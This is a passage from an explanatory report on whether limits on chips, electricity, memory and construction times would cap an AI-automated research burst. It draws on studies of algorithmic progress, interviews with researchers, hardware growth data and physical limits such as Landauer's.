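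With today's abilities, AI on a fixed supply of chips would therefore speed up tuning and recombining known methods much more than inventing new ones. Gains could be rapid at first, but they would shrink as the good combinations ran out, unless people or better models kept adding new methods.

### Gains that depend on the size of the training run

An improvement that works on one chip may be worth more or less in a company's largest training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify which changes were responsible.

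They took a small modern model, reversed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the changes they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. From other published work, they estimated that the changes they had not tested added less than another tenfold. That puts the total gain for small models below 100-fold, far less than 22,000-fold.

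Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that matter more as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the curves to the size of training runs in 2017 gives about 77 times. But the later changes to transformers that they tested gave nearly the same proportional gain at every size.

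Extending the curves to 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers accounts for 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and training data for another 3.7-fold. Together these multiply to about 1,300-fold, leaving only about 2.6-fold for everything else. Cunningham and colleagues report the implied pace as 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Over eleven years, those rates compound to roughly 100-fold and 22,000-fold.

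Suppose a new design's advantage over the old one doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If a company's training runs grow fourfold a year, that advantage grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, even if the company discovers nothing else. The company would record this as steady software progress. If it could buy no more chips and its training runs stopped growing, the yearly gain would stop too, although the company would keep the advantage it already had.

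A burst on fixed chips would therefore start without one source of past progress, though new designs could still help at the existing scale. By this estimate, switching from LSTMs to transformers would have produced a gain of about 77-fold even if nobody had bought another chip after 2017.

Researchers would also need to recognise such designs in tests small enough for their limited compute. The transformer suggests that this is possible, because its growing lead was already measurable in models with between 1.6 million and 29 million adjustable connections, although Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design would win. Small tests can also mislead. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using relatively little data as models grew, partly because they had run their experiments on small models. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022. The two approaches are about equally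 efficient at the sizes that Kaplan's team tested and diverge only in larger runs, so more small experiments of the same kind might not have exposed the mistake.

The exact figures are uncertain, partly because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from tiny models to ones that used vastly more compute. Their total of 3,360 is also six or seven times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. Part of that difference may come from an error in the earlier estimate, which one critic thinks is about ten times too high. The experiments covered only initial training, and improvements to later training may depend less on size.

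### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers have experience of tight compute budgets that no outside dataset records. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Nearly all could discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth.

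Limited compute came up in ten of the interviews as a reason for companies to keep their best research models to themselves, since compute used to serve customers can't also be used for research. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. This implies that the chips already have a valuable use besides serving customers, but it doesn't show how much a shortage would slow an automated laboratory. A professor expected people to be the constraint once AI could complete whole research projects, and thought companies would then try to remove people from the process.

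The sample can't establish what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and another ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Limited compute came up in ten interviews, but some of the other fifteen participants may also think it matters. The interviews also took place before the rapid improvement that TasteVal measured from December 2025.

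In an earlier study, Leibowich and colleagues asked five researchers how much faster progress would be if AI had fully automated AI research. The answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. If these were the largest speedups possible with fixed compute, and labour and compute had equal weights, they would correspond to σ between 0.5 and 0.81. The answers of five randomly chosen researchers would have a 94% chance of spanning the field's median answer. But these five were not a random sample, and the median could be wrong about a situation that nobody has experienced.

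One estimate is that having ten times less compute would slow AI researchers by about 40%. If labour and compute had equal weights, the growth formula would predict a larger loss, of 57 to 76% for σ between 0.7 and 2. Compute may therefore matter less to today's researchers than equal weights imply.

Taken literally, the 40% figure also implies a much higher cap on speed. At σ = 0.83, it corresponds to a weight on compute of about 18%, which raises the cap from 32 times today's speed to nearly 5,000 times. If the slowdown were 60% instead, the cap would be about 200 times. A researcher could easily misjudge the slowdown by that much, so the answer is some evidence against a very low cap but is too imprecise to estimate the cap. The answer is also hard to reconcile with the range of 2 to 20, perhaps because researchers expect obstacles to automation besides compute, or because they can't imagine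 research with almost unlimited labour.

### A randomised trial of labour and compute

Ho and Whitfill, and Cunningham and colleagues, propose randomised experiments that would replace such guesses with measurements. Managers normally give the most chips to the teams and ideas they think most promising, so a well-supplied team might do better only because its people or ideas were better. Assigning labour and compute to teams at random would remove that bias.

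Adding a modest amount of labour would reveal little about σ, because its possible values predict similar speeds. Taking compute away from a team costs little and raises the ratio of labour to compute much further, as an AI burst would. The table shows how much of its speed the team would keep, according to the growth formula with equal weights.

| Compute, relative to normal | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
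|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 24% | 28% | 32% | 43% |
| One-hundredth | 4% | 6% | 10% | 30% |

A company would need to test several levels of compute, because a single cut can't separate the effect of σ from that of the weight on compute. With AI researchers, it could run many identical copies on the same problem and vary both the number of copies and the chips they use. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows that random assignment is practical on a small scale. METR gave people eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight. The pilot varied the quality of the AI help and didn't test the effect of compute.

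A trial that gives teams different amounts of compute would also have to keep them from using each other's results. Otherwise a team with few chips could rely on experiments run by teams with more. The company would then have to retest the improvements in a large training run, because a team with a hundredth of the compute might appear to do well by finding improvements that work only in small models.

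## Measurements of chips, electricity and building times: whether the stock is fixed

Tests such as TasteVal give every researcher the same fixed amount of chip time, but AI companies keep adding chips. The world's computing capacity for AI has recently grown by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 a year. At that rate, the hardware available would grow only slightly during a three-month burst, but could grow more than tenfold during a three-year one.

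### How much computing capacity exists

Researchers often count AI computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of arithmetic. The world had more than 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The number of chips is higher because many are weaker than an H100. Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025.

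In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October 2026, it found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The January figure includes the rush of 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to the next few years. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

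Even three months of production is large compared with what one company uses. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100 equivalents of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents in use at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

These totals measure arithmetic capacity, but the number of AI researchers a company can run also depends on its chips' memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

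### Whether electricity can keep up

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centres together used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. It expects them to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030. According to Our World in Data, AI-focused data centres would then use about as much electricity as all other data centres combined.

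That does not look like enough electricity for computing capacity to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Nvidia's B200 chip, released in 2024, does roughly three times as much computing per watt as its A100 from 2020. At that pace, efficiency would rise about fourfold in five years. With three times the electricity, AI data centres could then do about 12 times as much computing in 2030 as in 2025, but growth of 2.5-fold a year would require nearly 100 times as much.

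Either computing will grow more slowly or the IEA's projection is too low. The same calculation also falls short for 2025. Electricity use rose 1.5-fold and efficiency rose by about a third, which implies that computing doubled, but Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled. Part of the gap is probably due to timing, because the IEA counts electricity used over the whole year, while the chip estimates include everything sold by December.

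Adding power supply is slow. Many data centre developers in the United States face long waits for a grid connection and plan to burn natural gas on site instead. The IEA calculates that they need 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand to make the supply reliable. Only about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and manufacturers can't keep up.

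### Memory and packaging

An AI chip combines, in one package, an advanced processor and high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and expensive. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors, and three companies make most of the memory. Production also depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build.

Memory and packaging limit chip production the most. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025. Buying the rest would have let them make at most about 11% more chips. Epoch AI puts their share of advanced processor capacity at only about 11%, and considers this capacity a softer limit because they could outbid the makers of phones and personal computers. In principle they could have obtained nine times as many processors, but they would not have had enough memory to go with them.

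The IEA says the memory shortage will probably last until at least the end of 2027. Memory companies could shift some production from phones and games consoles to AI, but they are also short of factory space. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, says in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that only a handful of companies can build the special factories memory companies need, and those builders have no free capacity.

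### Taking chips from other uses

A company can put more hardware into a burst without buying any by moving chips from other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and running its products in 2025, and that research got a larger share in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

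The easiest way to reallocate compute is to move it from experiments to AI researchers, and this has already begun. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at or below 1%, and it can't grow another 100-fold if it is now above 1%.

This growth could end quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. If agents used 5% of a company's research compute and the total were fixed, four doublings would bring their share to 80%, and a fifth would be impossible.

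The benefit to research would peak even earlier, because agents and experiments compete for the same chips. If AI does all the research, σ is 1, and labour and experiments have equal weights, then research effort is proportional to the square root of the product of the agents' share of chips and the experiments' share. Raising the agents' share from 1% to 10% triples research effort, and raising it from 10% to 50% increases effort by another two-thirds. Effort falls beyond 50%, and is a fifth below the peak at 80%.

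A company could also move chips from serving customers to research. If half of its compute runs products, moving all of it would double the research compute. The world's stock doubles in about nine months through ordinary growth, so the company would give up its revenue for a modest gain. Companies already face a milder version of this choice. In spring 2026, Anthropic's subscribers found their allowances running out faster at busy times, and OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged.

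The largest reserve of chips belongs to other organisations. The five leading AI developers together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, around 40% of the world's stock of 15 million. If OpenAI had obtained the entire stock and used it only for research, its research compute would have grown about 17-fold, equivalent to about three years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. This is an extreme upper bound, since every other user would have had to give up its chips.

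A company can quickly move chips from one project to another. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model to more secure computing environments because of concerns about the model's hacking abilities. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the number of chips training Astra-class models by trial and error fell by 59% over the following week. Similar work on other models grew by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. A burst could therefore draw on a company's other chips within days. After that one-time gain, it could grow only as fast as its software improved and new chips arrived.

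### How long new hardware takes

Developers can fine-tune an existing model in days or weeks, but training a new one takes about three months. Manufacturers need many months to adapt their factories to a new chip technology and print a useful number of chips, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*.

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how the delay grows with the amount a company invests in its compute:

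| Way of getting more compute | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Close to zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Expanding an existing chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
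| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Overall, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Investors also want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, so longer construction delays their decisions. If OpenAI's compute had kept growing at its then-current rate of 2.2-fold a year, the company would have had a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI calculated that the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

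Delays could be shorter. Epoch AI notes that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years, and that developers can seek permits before they have funding. The predicted slowdown has not appeared in the most recent spending figures. OpenAI's spending on compute is now growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI also found that the largest computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

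This growth is weak evidence about the longest delays, those for building entirely new factories, because companies can still get more chips by expanding existing factories and, for processors, by outbidding other buyers. The longest delays would matter most once companies had exhausted those options, and the memory shortage suggests that one part of the industry is already close to that point.

### How much the stock would grow during a burst

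The table shows how much hardware a burst would gain if the world's stock kept growing at the rates Epoch AI measured. For comparison, the last column shows the improvement in software efficiency under the middle values of Forethought's model, which keeps hardware fixed.

| Length of burst | Stock at 2.5-fold a year | Stock at 3.3-fold a year | Software efficiency in Forethought's middle case |
|---|---|---|---|
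| 3 months | 1.26 times | 1.35 times | About 400 times |
| 1 year | 2.5 times | 3.3 times | Several million times |
| 3 years | 16 times | 36 times | More than 100 million times |

The stock would grow by about a quarter to a third in three months. Companies would have ordered nearly all the new chips before the burst began, so even very capable AI could do little to increase the number. It is therefore reasonable to treat the stock as fixed for a burst this short.

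The assumption that the stock is fixed becomes doubtful over a year. If software improved as fast as in Forethought's middle case, tripling the hardware would add little to the total. But new chips matter much more if experiments are the bottleneck. In the formula with σ at 0.83 and equal weights, a fixed number of chips caps research at 32 times today's speed. The cap rises in proportion to the compute available for experiments, so it would be 80 to 106 times today's speed after a year of ordinary growth and roughly 500 to 1,150 times after three years.

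These figures would be higher if better software let experiments use less compute, and lower if experiments had to grow with the largest training runs.

Growth over three years is much harder to predict. Power shortages and long construction times could slow it, while AI that helps make chips could speed it up. Growth in Burtsev's hardware scenarios is 28% a year, whereas the world's stock has recently grown by about that much every three months.

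### AI that designs and builds chips

New chips extend an AI burst roughly as new fuel extends a reactor's run, but better AI could help produce those chips. Two of Forethought's three feedback loops work this way. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the kind of research that companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML do, and existing factories make better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build more factories.

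As with r for software, either loop accelerates if each doubling of its inputs more than doubles its output. Historically, each doubling of research on computing hardware has produced about five doublings of computing per dollar. Forethought expects a lower return in future, because AI would supply only the thinking and progress gets harder near physical limits. It still expects the return to be probably above one doubling, and estimates a chance of about 65% that this loop alone would accelerate.

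The argument for production is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials do not become too scarce. If the robots also improve, output more than doubles. Forethought estimates an 80% chance of acceleration from production alone and 90% from all three loops together. It calls these estimates very rough, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

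Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) studied feedback loops in software and hardware together. According to Chan and colleagues, the study found that sufficiently fast automation of research in both could in principle set off an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Nobody has good data on which tasks those would be. Chip research may be harder to automate than software research, because it requires physical experiments and experienced staff pass on much of their knowledge in person.

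A strong feedback loop can still be slow. Suppose it takes a year to develop a better chip, adapt a factory and make enough chips to matter. A three-month burst would end before the first improved chips arrived, and a one-year burst would end just as they did. A three-year burst would allow about three such rounds, but not a new factory, unless AI greatly shortened the four to five years that construction now takes.

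Forethought therefore finds it fairly plausible that a software burst would slow after about three orders of magnitude of progress, followed by slower growth from more and better hardware. In that case, fixed hardware would end the first burst but would not permanently stop the acceleration.

### Revenue that pays for more chips

Better AI also earns more money, which companies can spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues use the theory by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek to work out when this would make progress accelerate. They add up the strengths of three kinds of loop, and progress accelerates if the sum is above 1:

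- In the software loop, better AI improves the software that makes AI better.
- In a second set of loops, revenue pays for more training compute and data, which raise AI's capability directly.
- In a third set, revenue pays for more compute to run experiments and AI researchers, which then improve the software.

The strength of each loop is the product of its steps. Suppose a 1% gain in capability raises revenue by 0.5%, and 1% more training compute and data raises capability by 0.4%. The second kind of loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the third kind also adds 0.2, the total is 1.1, so progress would accelerate, whereas with fixed hardware it would fade.

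The condition does not determine how soon this would happen. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop. Their formula assumes that compute and data accumulate in proportion to revenue. But when memory factories are already at full capacity, extra money may mostly raise the price of memory until the factories expand.

This loop already operates to some extent. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. But Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, and the IEA adds that data centres have become too expensive for technology companies to fund entirely themselves. The stock's growth therefore depends partly on what investors expect AI to earn, and a loss of confidence could slow it even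 if AI were improving quickly.

Heim says that TSMC needs to run its chip factories at about 80% of capacity to stay in business, so it has little reason to build for demand that may never come. It still planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026.

A country's chip supply is not fixed under export controls either. The United States has tried to stop China from buying advanced chips since 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. The true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

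### Physical limits on hardware

If the hardware loops kept running, they would eventually meet physical limits. Forethought estimates how far away these are:

| Source of growth | Remaining room |
|---|---|
| Better chips within the current technology | About 2 orders of magnitude |
| Better chips close to Landauer's limit | About 6 in total |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | About 5 |
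| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | About 9 more |

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. A bit of memory can be in either of two states, and erasing it puts it in the same one, whichever it was in before. This lowers the memory's entropy, a measure of disorder, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), not the multiplication factor. Total entropy cannot fall, so the erasure must release at least kT ln 2 of heat into surroundings at temperature T. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

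Today's chips use far more energy than this limit requires. An H100 uses 700 watts to do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is enough to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's limit. A single operation erases many bits, so efficiency can improve by a factor of less than 240 million. If each operation had to erase 240 bits, a millionfold improvement would remain, which matches Forethought's six orders of magnitude.

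Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. In theory, a computer could avoid the limit by working reversibly, so that its results always contained enough information to recover its inputs. Forethought accepts that this could allow more progress. But real chips may stop improving well before they reach the limit, because they use energy to move data and must switch reliably at high speed.

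The production estimates would require an industry very different from today's. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing used tens of gigawatts in mid-2026. Multiplying 30 gigawatts by 100,000, or five orders of magnitude, gives 3,000 terawatts, about 150 times the power humanity now uses for all purposes and nearly 2% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as the Earth receives, which roughly matches the further nine orders of magnitude. Capturing that energy would require solar collectors all around the Sun, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

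The energy figures follow from well-tested physics, but the estimates of how closely industry could approach these limits are guesses. If chips continued to improve as fast as they did between the A100 and the B200, the limits would be too far away to affect a burst of a few years. Two orders of magnitude of improvement would take about 17 years, and six would take about 50.
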